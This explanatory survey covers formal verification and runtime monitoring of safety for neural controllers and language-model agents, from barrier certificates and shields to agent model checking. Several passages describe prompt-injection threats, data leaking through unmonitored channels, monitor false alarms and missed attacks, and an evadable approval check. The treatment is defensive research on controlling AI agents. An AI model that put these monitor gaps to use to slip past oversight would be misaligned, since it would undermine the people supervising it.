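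*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) avoids that by using straight-line bounds like those for the lane controller. It extends the bounds to cover the network's slopes, which the continuous-time condition requires, and splits the state space wherever the bounds are inconclusive. Two checks that took a general-purpose solver 11 and 30 minutes took this method 2 and 6 seconds. The method also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in under three minutes, while the solver ran out of time. The hardest case used a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, but it took 36 minutes and split the state space into more than three million pieces.

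These certificates are *control barrier functions*, which require only that some permitted input would keep the state in the set. They prove that the system can be controlled safely. To prove that a particular neural controller is safe, an engineer would also have to show that it applies such inputs.

Certificates are harder to obtain for systems with randomness because the verifier has to bound an average over all possible disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that its method for training networks with guaranteed bounds is practical only up to about five state variables. The paper also offers a method for larger systems, but its guarantee is statistical, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

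### Allowing temporary increases with k-induction

A natural choice of set sometimes fails because the system leaves it briefly and then returns. Suppose two quantities follow

x′ = 1.2y and y′ = 0.5x

and both start between −0.5 and 0.5. If y is 0.5, the next x is 0.6, which is outside the starting square. After two steps, however, both quantities are exactly 0.6 times their original size, so the system is always back in the square by then.

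*k-induction*, a technique from the verification of reactive systems, turns this into a proof by looking k steps ahead. Wooding and colleagues use these conditions:

```
B(x) ≤ 0                       for every starting state x
B(x) > (k − 1)ε                for every forbidden state x
B after one step ≤ B(x) + ε    whenever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε
B after k steps ≤ B(x)         whenever B(x) ≤ 0
```

B may rise by up to ε in each step, but after k steps it must be no higher than it was before them. It can therefore reach at most (k − 1)ε, and B must be higher than that in every forbidden state. With k = 1, these are the conventional conditions. In the example, B can be the larger of |x| and |y|, minus 0.5. With k = 2 and ε = 0.2, this proves that |x| never exceeds 0.7, so |x| stays within a limit of 1.

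Wooding and colleagues found a certificate that fails the conventional conditions, and they conclude that only k-induction could give them a valid solution. However, their test shows only that this function fails. Whenever k-induction works, an ordinary invariant also exists, namely the original set together with every state the system can reach from it in fewer than k steps. For x and y, a rectangle with |x| ≤ 0.6 and |y| ≤ 0.5 is enough. K-induction allows a simpler function, which may be easier to find, but the verifier has to reason about k steps at once. If the system contains a neural controller, that means k passes through it.

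### Dividing a system with contracts

An *assume-guarantee contract* lets an engineer verify one component at a time, which helps avoid state explosion. It pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. The component meets the contract if the guarantee holds in every run where the assumption holds.

Suppose two vehicles travel in neighbouring lanes with no wind, and each can push the other sideways by up to a fifth of its own distance from the centre of its lane. The first vehicle's contract assumes that the second stays within 0.5 metres of its centre, and guarantees that the first does too. The second vehicle can then push the first by at most 0.1 metres, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the first meets its contract. The second has the same contract with the roles reversed, and meets it for the same reason.

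The two proofs can rely on each other without being circular because each guarantee about the next step depends only on where both vehicles are now. Both guarantees hold at the start, so both hold after one step, then after two, and so on. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contracts of this kind, in which every agent may rely on all the others to keep their obligations.

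The same reasoning fails for liveness properties. If a caseworker promises to answer an appeal once the reviewer has signed it, and the reviewer promises to sign once the caseworker has answered, both can keep their promises by waiting forever.

Contracts can also hide a gap if nobody is responsible for making an assumption true. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the service supplies a limit of $10,000 instead of $100, the agent can pay out $9,000 without breaking its contract. The company needs a second contract in which the service guarantees that its authorisations are valid.

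A company can safely replace a component with one that assumes less or guarantees more. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines this relation as *refinement*. For example, a new refund agent that stays within $100 even when the service is faulty could replace the current one without anyone repeating the proofs for the other components.

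Someone still has to find assumptions that are weak enough for the neighbours to satisfy and strong enough to be useful. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) treats the neighbours' effects on each component as disturbances, calculates how much disturbance the component can tolerate, and adjusts assumptions and guarantees in turn until they are compatible. Sometimes no compatible set exists. If each vehicle could push the other by 0.3 times its distance from the centre instead of 0.2, the bound after one step would be 0.8r + 0.3r = 1.1r, and no value of r would work for both.

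### Deductive proof for hybrid systems

Engineers can also write the proof themselves and have a computer check it. *Differential dynamic logic* is a language for such proofs about hybrid systems. It describes a system as a program that can assign values, make choices, test conditions, repeat itself and follow differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that program α can reach, so a typical safety claim looks like this:

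start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means the control loop runs any number of times. To prove the claim, the engineer supplies an inductive invariant that implies safety. The rules for differential equations work much like the continuous-time barrier condition, so the engineer doesn't have to solve the equations.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle. The car can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b, while a disturbance of up to d alters its acceleration either way. The invariant is that the car still has room to stop:

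distance to obstacle > v² / (2(b − d))

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared and disturbances can change its acceleration by up to d = 1 metre per second squared. It may accelerate only if it would still have enough room to stop at its next chance to brake. If it accelerates at A = 2 metres per second squared and that chance comes within half a second, it needs about 68 metres.

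KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks every step of such a proof and automates some of them, but it can't automate them all because the general problem is undecidable. The proofs also need upkeep. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) used an existing model and proof for a vehicle controller, but had to redo the proof from scratch because recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer offered several of the commands the old proof relied on.

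### A learned controller for collision avoidance

A network with hundreds of neurons is far too complicated for a proof of this kind. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to keep it out of the proof. They begin with a *control envelope*, a set of rules that permits every action known to be safe and leaves the choice among them open. An engineer proves in the logic that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. It then remains to show that

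invariant holds → the network's action obeys the envelope

This question concerns one pass through the network, with no loop or time limit. If the answer is yes for every state in the invariant, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network.

The method was applied to eight neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid collisions. It used an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each network handles a different case of what advice the pilot last received, and each has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered the networks' full range of inputs, but only for cases where the other aircraft flies level.

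The two networks for pilots whose last advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a pilot is climbing as advised when the network's advice changes to descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For each unsafe network, the program found the first violation within 84 minutes and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to map all the violations. Engineers can use the results to identify situations where the network needs retraining or a fallback.

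The two proofs hold only if the other aircraft doesn't climb or descend. When Teuber and colleagues let it do so, they found violations for both of those networks too. The analysis also left out the networks' "clear of conflict" message, so it doesn't cover a failure to warn the pilot.

The same logic has since helped to uncover faults outside the controller. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single-lane stretch of highway never collides with the cars ahead or behind, on a trip of any length. When they applied the result to a neural controller, they found that the simulator used to train it didn't match the written specification. They also found many counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

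### Where these proofs stop

A failed search for a certificate does not show whether the system is safe. The system may be unsafe, or the certificate may need a larger network, a polynomial of higher degree or tighter bounds. For some systems, no function of the chosen type will work. Korda points out that some stable systems with polynomial equations have no polynomial certificate that proves their stability. An agency that requires a certificate before approving a system will therefore reject some safe systems, and the developer may be unable to tell whether to fix the system or keep searching.

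To show that no step leaves a set, the verifier still has to bound the neural network controller's output over the whole set, which is often much larger than the sets in a step-by-step analysis. An invariant avoids repeating the analysis at each step and the errors that build up as a result, but it does not make the network smaller. Korda's experiments reached 50 state variables and several hundred neurons.

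Finally, the proof needs a limit on what the environment can do. In the lane example with a wind of up to w, the smallest set that the vehicle can't leave is |x| ≤ 5w, so the 1-metre limit is safe for any wind up to 0.2 metres per step. A steady wind of 0.21 would push a vehicle that starts at 0.5 past the 1-metre limit on the eleventh step. Engineers can measure the wind and add a margin.

It is much harder to set such a limit on people's behaviour. The bank from the earlier example lends to 40% of each group and must keep the gap in credit scores below 150 points. If the model allows any repayment rate, every borrower in group A might default while every borrower in group B repays. The gap would then grow by 0.4 × (150 + 75) = 90 points in a year, from its starting value of 100 to 190. No invariant therefore exists for this lending plan unless someone can justify a narrower range of repayment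 rates.

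## What can be verified about language-model agents?

Language models are far too large for the tools that verify small controllers, so researchers who want to verify an agent usually describe only the software around its model, which determines what the agent can do. They assume the model may choose any action the software permits. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that picks an action at each step by no stated rule.

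### An agent that may do anything its software permits

Suppose the office now wants its email agent to send emails based on the confidential file, but only if a reviewer has approved. Once the agent has read the file, the mail program blocks any email unless the program has an approval on record. The agent can read the file, ask for approval (which the reviewer always gives), or send an email.

The analyst records whether the agent has read the file and whether an approval is on record. An approval is *outdated* if the agent has read the file since the reviewer gave it, because the reviewer could not have known what the agent would learn. Otherwise it is *current*. The office forbids sending email on an outdated approval. The analyst's model contains no prompts, text or language-model weights.

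| State | After "read" | After "ask" | After "send" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unread, no approval | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Read, no approval | 2 | 4 | blocked |
| 3. Unread, current approval | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Read, current approval | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Read, outdated approval | 5 | 4 | forbidden |

A model checker starts from state 1 and follows every action. The first round adds states 2 and 3, the second adds 4 and 5, and the third finds the forbidden step. In the counterexample, "ask, read, send", the agent gets approval before it has seen anything confidential and then reads the file. The mail program lets the email through because it checks only that an approval exists. A tester who tried the natural order, "read, ask, send", would have found nothing wrong.

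The office can fix this by having the mail program delete the approval whenever the agent reads the file. Reading then leads from states 3 and 4 to state 2, so state 5 is unreachable and the search ends with four states. Those four states cover all of the about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions, as well as every longer sequence.

The proof holds whatever the language model writes, because the model's text affects the recorded state only by selecting an action, and the search has already followed every action from every reachable state. An attacker who hides instructions in an incoming email, or a developer who retrains or replaces the model, may change which action the model selects but cannot make the mail program send a message it blocks.

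This argument requires the list of actions to include every channel through which information could leave the office. If the agent can also search the web, it could paste a sentence from the file into a search query, and the information would leave without any email.

The recorded facts must also be detailed enough to represent the violation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a user's calendar. The appointment clashes with a work meeting with someone called Bob, so the assistant offers to move the meeting. The user agrees, and the conversation leaks the appointment. A model that records only "the agent rescheduled a meeting, with permission" can't represent this leak. The paper draws on *information-flow control*, which labels data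 by sensitivity and checks the labels whenever data moves. An analyst who can't inspect a message can assume that anything the agent writes after seeing the appointment might reveal it. That assumption is safe, but it rules out many harmless messages.

Some requirements depend on facts that no record of tool calls contains. One of the 23 rule templates in *AgentVerify* forbids deceptive replies to people. A model checker can apply it only after a person or another program has decided which replies are deceptive, and if that decision is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the agent follows the rule.

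Liveness properties are also a problem. If the model may take any permitted action, it may read the file forever, so the requirement that the agent eventually answers each request fails. The analyst can assume the model won't do this, but the proof then depends on the model's behaviour. It is safer for the software to pass the request to a person after, say, ten steps.

### Checking agent workflows

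Many developers restrict their agents further with a *workflow graph*, in which nodes are tasks and arrows show which tasks may come next. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, and checks them before deployment. The program looks for structural faults, such as tasks with no way out, and for violations of safety rules about the order of tasks.

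A program can check that a person always reviews the material after an agent reads a file and before it sends an email. The program turns this rule into a machine with three states: "nothing unreviewed", "unreviewed material" and "violated". It then pairs each task in the graph with each state and searches the pairs. A graph with 5,000 tasks has at most 15,000 pairs, which helps explain why *Agentproof* reports that checks of that size take under a second. If the search finds a violation, the program returns the path that leads to it.

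Dantas and colleagues tried the program on 18 workflows. They reported that 27% had structural faults and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. They selected the workflows themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to how common such faults are in practice.

Checks before deployment can be applied to some agents that plan as they go, as most deployed agents do, although Dantas and colleagues conclude that this is impossible. The agent in the office example follows no workflow, yet the proof covers every plan it could make, because the tools and the mail program's rules are fixed in advance. The analyst loses only the extra restrictions that a workflow would provide. An agent that can write and run its own code is much harder to cover, because it has an enormous number of possible actions.

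Fang aims to check every possible run of an agent, but the reported experiment checked only recorded runs. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, with 15 tools, worked through 15 invented scenarios of 8 to 42 steps, and a program then checked each recording against the rules. The program's accuracy was 86.67%, equivalent to 13 of the 15 scenarios. A simpler method that checked each action separately scored 80%, equivalent to 12, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

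Fang suggests that the simpler method did well because many scenarios involved breaking a rule about a single action. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of checking the order of actions. It also measures only how well the rules recognise violations in runs that took place, whereas the main reason to use model checking is that it covers runs that haven't happened.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) applies model checking to one plan at a time. A language model translates a written plan into a *Kripke structure*, which is a set of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it, and translates the requirement into temporal logic. A model checker then checks whether the plan meets the requirement. GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives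 it found. But nobody checked whether the Kripke structures matched the plans, so a correct verdict may have come from an incorrect translation.

State explosion makes systems with several agents harder to check. Dantas and colleagues found only two studies that verified such systems, and both treated the whole system as a single machine.

It can be even harder to determine what one participant can bring about regardless of what the others do, for instance whether an official can always stop the system. An algorithm can answer this efficiently if every participant sees the whole state, but the question is undecidable if participants see only part of it and remember everything they have seen. Language-model agents are usually in that position because they can't see one another's reasoning.

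### Machine-checked proofs about workflows

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check in full. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use it to check workflows in which a language model carries out the individual steps. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which it is supposed to establish. A workflow for repairing software might look like this:

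| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | there is a bug report | the fault's location is known |
| Write a fix | the fault's location is known | there is a fix, with evidence that it works |
| Verify the fix | there is a fix, with evidence that it works | the tests pass |

Lean checks that each step in a workflow gets everything it needs from earlier steps. Workflows often fail this check. In one case, the verification step needed evidence from the previous step but had no access to the earlier conversation. In another, a workflow for multiple-choice questions was supposed to judge each answer independently but judged them one after another in the same conversation, so earlier judgements could influence later ones.

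The proofs rest on an assumption called *LLMExec*:

preconditions hold → the model can produce a result that meets the postconditions

The proof about the office agent shows that the forbidden email can't go out even if the model chooses badly at every step. A proof under LLMExec shows that the workflow gives a capable model everything it needs to succeed, but not that a particular model will succeed. Even if a 20-step workflow is flawless, a model that meets its postconditions 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, completes it without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

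Wang and colleagues examine the recording of a run afterwards to find out whether the assumption held. Lean checks the precisely defined conditions, ordinary programs check others, and a language model judges those stated only in words.

The researchers also tested whether workflows that pass the proof work better. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the workflows and their conditions. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other language models.

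| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

The passing workflows did better with all five models on both benchmarks, but three workflows is a very small sample. Even if every passing workflow on one benchmark had outperformed every failing one, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The results also measure task success, so they are not direct evidence that the passing workflows are safer.

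Wang and colleagues manually checked the 1,460 conditions that Claude had written for these 12 workflows and found 36 errors (2.5%). Correcting them changed none of the verdicts. Most of the errors made conditions too permissive. Such conditions are more dangerous in a safety proof than overly strict ones because they can let a faulty workflow pass.

Another of their tests supports checking whole paths. Of 40 workflows for the questions about AI papers, 21 failed the proof. When the researchers removed the conditions on the workflow as a whole, only 8 still failed. The other 13 had faults that conditions on individual steps could not detect.

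### Calculating the chance of a violation

An analysis that lets the model choose any action treats likely and very unlikely mistakes the same way. To distinguish them, an analyst can attach a probability to each step. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state and has a 0.1 chance per step of becoming exposed, for instance by reading sensitive data. Once exposed, it has a 0.2 chance per step of committing a violation. Otherwise it stays in its current state.

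This is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances at each step depend only on the current state. There are three ways for a violation to occur within three steps:

```
safe → exposed → violated            0.1 × 0.2         = 0.020
safe → exposed → exposed → violated  0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2   = 0.016
safe → safe → exposed → violated     0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2   = 0.018

total = 0.054
```

For longer runs it is easier to update the probability of each state one step at a time:

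| Steps | Safe | Exposed | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.217 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.241 | 0.410 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 |

After n steps, the chance of a violation is 1 − 2(0.9ⁿ) + 0.8ⁿ. Both powers shrink towards zero, so without a time limit the chance tends to 1, as it does in the model that Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted.

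*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, describes a monitor that uses Markov chains. Wang and Wei record runs of an agent, reduce each moment to a state made up of a few yes/no facts, and count how often each state follows another. In one household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on at the next step 31 times, an estimated probability of 16.8%. During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor warns the agent or stops it.

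### What recorded runs leave out

A transition that never occurs in the recordings gets a probability of zero in the learned chain. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of moving straight from safe to violated, and this is the only way it can fail. The chance of never seeing this in 600 recorded steps is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 55%. In that case, the learned chain would have no path to a violation, and a model checker would report the same result as for a system that blocks the action. With 95% confidence, 600 steps without a violation show only that the chance per step is below about 0.5%. At 0.5% per step, an agent has a 39% chance of a violation within 100 steps.

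Wang and Wei reduce this problem by *smoothing*, which adds one imaginary observation to every move that the analyst considers possible. If there are three possible moves, an unseen move gets a probability of 1/603 (0.17%) after 600 real observations, or 1/33 (3%) after 30. Smoothing therefore replaces the zero with a number that depends more on how much data there is than on how the agent behaves. It also can't help with states missing from the chain, and the published algorithm includes only states that appear in the recorded runs.

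For self-driving cars, they dropped smoothing and used plain frequencies, so unseen moves again got a probability of zero. A simulated car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some moves between states occur less than once in 100,000 steps, so guaranteeing the accuracy of a smoothed chain would have taken an impractical number of runs.

Wang and Wei's accuracy guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. An agent with an estimated 2% chance of a violation could therefore have a true chance of 12%. Even this guarantee would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 runs for each and say their aim was to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains. The guarantee also wouldn't cover the choice of which facts the state records. If the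 agent's next move depends on a fact it omits, more data won't correct the error.

The warnings helped in some cases. A household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of simulated tasks. When the monitor added warnings to the agent's prompt, that rate fell to 14.1%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%.

In the driving tests, which used the Apollo driving system instead of a language model, the monitor warned of every violation before it happened. At the lowest threshold it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios and was under a second in three of them. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the highest threshold, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

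*AgentGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that keeps updating its model while the agent runs. This could help if the agent's behaviour changes after deployment, but the model's probabilities still come only from what the agent has done so far.

### Certifying conversations by sampling

Testers can also estimate the risk without modelling the agent's states. They define a way of generating conversations at random, run many of them independently and count the harmful ones. *Lumos* (2025) provides a language for writing such tests as short programs. One example is a graph that links questions of similar meaning, each of which might draw out catastrophically dangerous information. A program can generate a conversation of several turns by following the links.

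Testing a sample of conversations gives a range for the probability of harm, calculated by a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If 5 of 1,000 tested conversations are harmful, the 95% range is 0.16% to 1.16%. If none are, the probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 conversations with none harmful.

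These bounds require no access to the model's weights and no assumptions about how it works, so they apply to the largest models as easily as to small ones. But they cover only conversations generated the same way as the tested ones. If testers draw five questions at random from a list of 200, with repeats allowed, there are 320 billion possible conversations. A clean result on 1,000 of them is consistent with almost a billion being harmful, and an attacker who searches for a harmful conversation needs to find only one. The bounds also don't cover questions outside the list, and they assume the judge's verdicts are correct.

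Guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. If a model is certified to answer safely with a probability of at least 99% at each turn, whatever has come before, the guarantee for 20 turns is only 0.99²⁰, or 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims to improve on this by dividing conversations into modes and giving each mode its own bound. Suppose the 99% figure applies only to questions about chemistry, other turns are 99.99% safe, and at most five of the 20 turns can be about chemistry. The guarantee for the whole conversation rises to 95%. In experiments on six language models, the measured safety was higher than the certified bounds, as it should be if the bounds are valid, but bounds too low to be useful would also pass this test. The improvement depends on showing that a user can't keep the conversation in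 the riskiest mode.

### The state of the evidence

The broadest assessment of these methods is the systematic review by Dantas and colleagues. They searched six databases in May 2026 for work since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements on language-model agents. They found 71 separate records, 38 of which met their criteria.

One person selected the review's studies. Three of the review's authors later screened the results of a repeated search and largely agreed with one another. They found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, including the one on AgentGuard, and judged three of the included studies to be off topic. The review is therefore a useful sample of the field but doesn't cover every relevant study.

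Its main conclusion is that no method achieves all five of these aims: never approving an unsafe plan, always approving a safe one, working on large problems, using specifications that capture what people mean, and leaving the agent useful. No algorithm can achieve the first two together for every agent with unlimited memory, because reachability for such agents is undecidable. The other three depend more on engineering, so future methods could do better on them.

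The review describes monitoring during execution as the most mature approach, but finds that its guarantees cover only single steps or a short stretch ahead. Methods that model-check a written plan have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software projects can take hundreds. This limit applies to methods whose models grow with the length of the plan. The proof about the office agent covers runs of any length, but the number of facts the analyst records limits it, and few requirements can be stated in terms of tool calls.

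Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine principal claims using GRADE, a system from medicine that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rated two claims moderate and seven very low. A very low rating means that further research would probably produce substantially different figures. The claims about Agentproof's speed and ProbGuard's warning times received this rating because each rests on a single study in a narrow setting. One of the two claims rated moderate is a 2024 finding that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, but developers have since released much newer models.

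Even these ratings are generous. The reviewers started each claim at "high" and lowered it for every weakness they found, but GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low". Starting there, all nine claims would be rated very low.

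## Can runtime enforcement replace verification in advance?

A *runtime enforcer* is a monitor that checks each action before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule, as the office's mail program does. Each block removes an arrow from the model of the system, so any state that could be reached only through that arrow becomes unreachable.

Someone still has to prove that the enforcer's blocks are sufficient, but that proof covers only the enforcer and its environment, which are usually much simpler than the agent's language model.

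### Blocking early enough

Suppose a car is heading towards a wall on a road made of squares. On each turn the controller raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the car then moves as many squares as its new speed. It crashes if its speed exceeds the number of empty squares ahead.

An enforcer blocks only actions that would cause a crash on the same turn. The car starts at speed 2, and the controller accelerates twice:

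```
              speed   empty squares ahead
start           2             8
accelerate      3             5
accelerate      4             1
```

The enforcer permits both actions because neither causes a crash. On the next turn the lowest speed available is 3 and there is only one empty square, so every action ends in a crash and the enforcer can't prevent one by blocking actions.

A *shield* prevents this by working out in advance the states from which the car can always avoid a crash. The calculation starts with the set of all states in which the car hasn't crashed. It removes any state whose actions all lead out of the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The table shows how many empty squares each speed requires after each round.

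| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round changes nothing at these speeds. While the car runs, the shield permits only actions that keep it in the final set. At speed 3 with five empty squares, the shield blocks acceleration, which would leave one square at a speed that needs six. It also blocks staying at speed 3, which would leave two squares where three are needed. The car has to brake, one turn before the simpler enforcer would have detected a problem.

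In every state in the final set, at least one action keeps the car in the set, and the shield blocks any action that doesn't. The set is therefore an inductive invariant of the shielded car, so the guarantee covers a trip of any length even though the shield checks one action at a time.

The email agent doesn't need this calculation, because refusing to send an email always leaves it in an acceptable state. In other office tasks, as in driving, refusing an action can leave the agent in an unacceptable state. Suppose a travel company forbids its agent from exceeding a fare limit or leaving a customer without a flight overnight. The agent cancels a booking in the afternoon and then finds that every remaining seat costs more than the limit. Blocking the purchase would leave the customer without a flight overnight, which breaks the second rule. A shield would have blocked the cancellation until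 the agent had reserved a seat within the limit.

A shield also needs a correct model of the surroundings. If the wall were a truck that could roll one square closer on each turn, no state would be safe, because the truck would eventually hit even a parked car. If the controller observes the state after a delay, the shield has to choose an action that is safe in every state the car might have reached in the meantime. Cano Córdoba extends shields to such controllers and tests them in a driving simulator.

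### Handing control to a simpler program

The *Simplex* design, from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the system. A switch hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state where the simple one could no longer keep it safe.

For the car, the simple controller could brake on every turn. Its proof takes one line. At speed v the car needs v(v − 1)/2 empty squares, and braking moves it v − 1 squares, which leaves at least

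v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2

The proof would be the same even if the complex controller were a neural network with a billion parameters.

Runtime enforcement reduces performance because a conservative switch sometimes overrides the complex controller when that controller would have stayed safe. A car that brakes whenever there is doubt about its software may be safe but of little use.

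Fulton and Platzer describe a way to generate the switching condition together with its proof. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into two monitors. One checks whether the proof covers the controller's chosen action, and the other checks whether the car has just moved as the model's equations predict. While the movement matches, a learning controller may choose only actions proven safe. If the movement stops matching, their algorithm lifts this restriction, because the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe. A refined version rewards the controller for returning to conditions that the model describes, but does not guarantee that it will return.

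Simplex is harder to apply to a language-model agent because few office tasks have a simple program that can finish them safely. The usual fallback is to stop or ask a person, but stopping halfway can itself cause harm, as in the case of the travel company's customer.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Blocking can prevent any violation of a safety property, provided the monitor detects the dangerous step in time and can block it. It can't enforce a liveness property, such as the rule that an agency must eventually answer every appeal, because no finite record can show that the rule has been broken. A 30-day deadline would make a violation detectable, but blocking an action on day 30 doesn't produce an answer. The monitor can only warn someone or pass the appeal on.

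*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that must read a file back after writing it to confirm the result. A monitor can easily block a write that lacks some required earlier step, but it can't make the agent perform a later one. The paper's system, Soteria, requires the agent to write a plan first and checks that every path that completes the task includes reading the file back.

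A monitor also records only the path that was executed, while some requirements compare several paths. If an agency rejects a woman's application, its record doesn't show how it would have treated a man with the same details. Software can sometimes test for this by running the classifier again with only the applicant's sex changed, and holding the decision if the results differ. The agency can't do this with a human officer, who would remember the first application.

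### Temporal rules for tool calls

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language for rules about the order and content of an agent's tool calls. One example is that every search must eventually lead to a citation:

G(search → F cite)

Before each call, the software adds the proposed call to the record of the run and checks the rules. It blocks the call only if some rule is already certain to fail. It can't evaluate rules containing "eventually" at that point, so it checks them after the run ends.

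Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on artificial procedures that required between 2 and 50 calls. Each model completed 360 runs under each of three settings. In one setting, nothing intervened. In another, called "block-and-warn", the software blocked a violating call and explained why, but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. Models rarely repeated a blocked call. Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, while the other two, both strong models, did slightly worse.

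The third setting ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three for four of the seven models, because a terminated run can't complete the rest of the procedure. The experiment measured how much of a procedure each model followed, so a company that cares only about preventing one dangerous call might still prefer termination.

### Detection and false alarms on recorded runs

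*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. Its five general rules each require an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, paying money, sending data outside, or changing devices and settings.

On AgentDojo, a set of tests where outsiders try to manipulate an agent, the rules raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). On STAC, a set of 483 multi-step attacks, they flagged the final harmful action in 347 (71.8%). But they also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22% to 38%).

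If one run in 100 were a successful attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones. That many false alarms would overwhelm most offices.

The false alarms come mainly from missing information. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of risky actions would have given the same results. An office that recorded its approvals could have far fewer false alarms, but the reduction can't be estimated from these recordings.

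In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful action, and in another 17.7% it came at that action. In both cases, an enforcer that checks each action before executing it would have been in time to block the final harmful action. However, the study replayed finished runs, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a block.

More specific rules, such as checking where a payee's details came from, separated attacks from normal work better, but they need a record that an attacker can't alter. The researchers' first version of this check was easy to evade, and they fixed it by linking each detail to the tool call that supplied it.

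### Gates instead of scores

Some monitors combine several warning signs into a single risk score. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that a good result on one check should never make up for a failure on another. The paper proposes *runtime assurance contracts*, in which an action may go ahead only if it passes every mandatory check. An unknown result counts as a failure.

Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. The gate that checks for current information blocks the order, so the agent has to refresh the list. A qualified clinician must then approve the order. If none is available before the deadline, the system waits or stops and never treats silence as approval.

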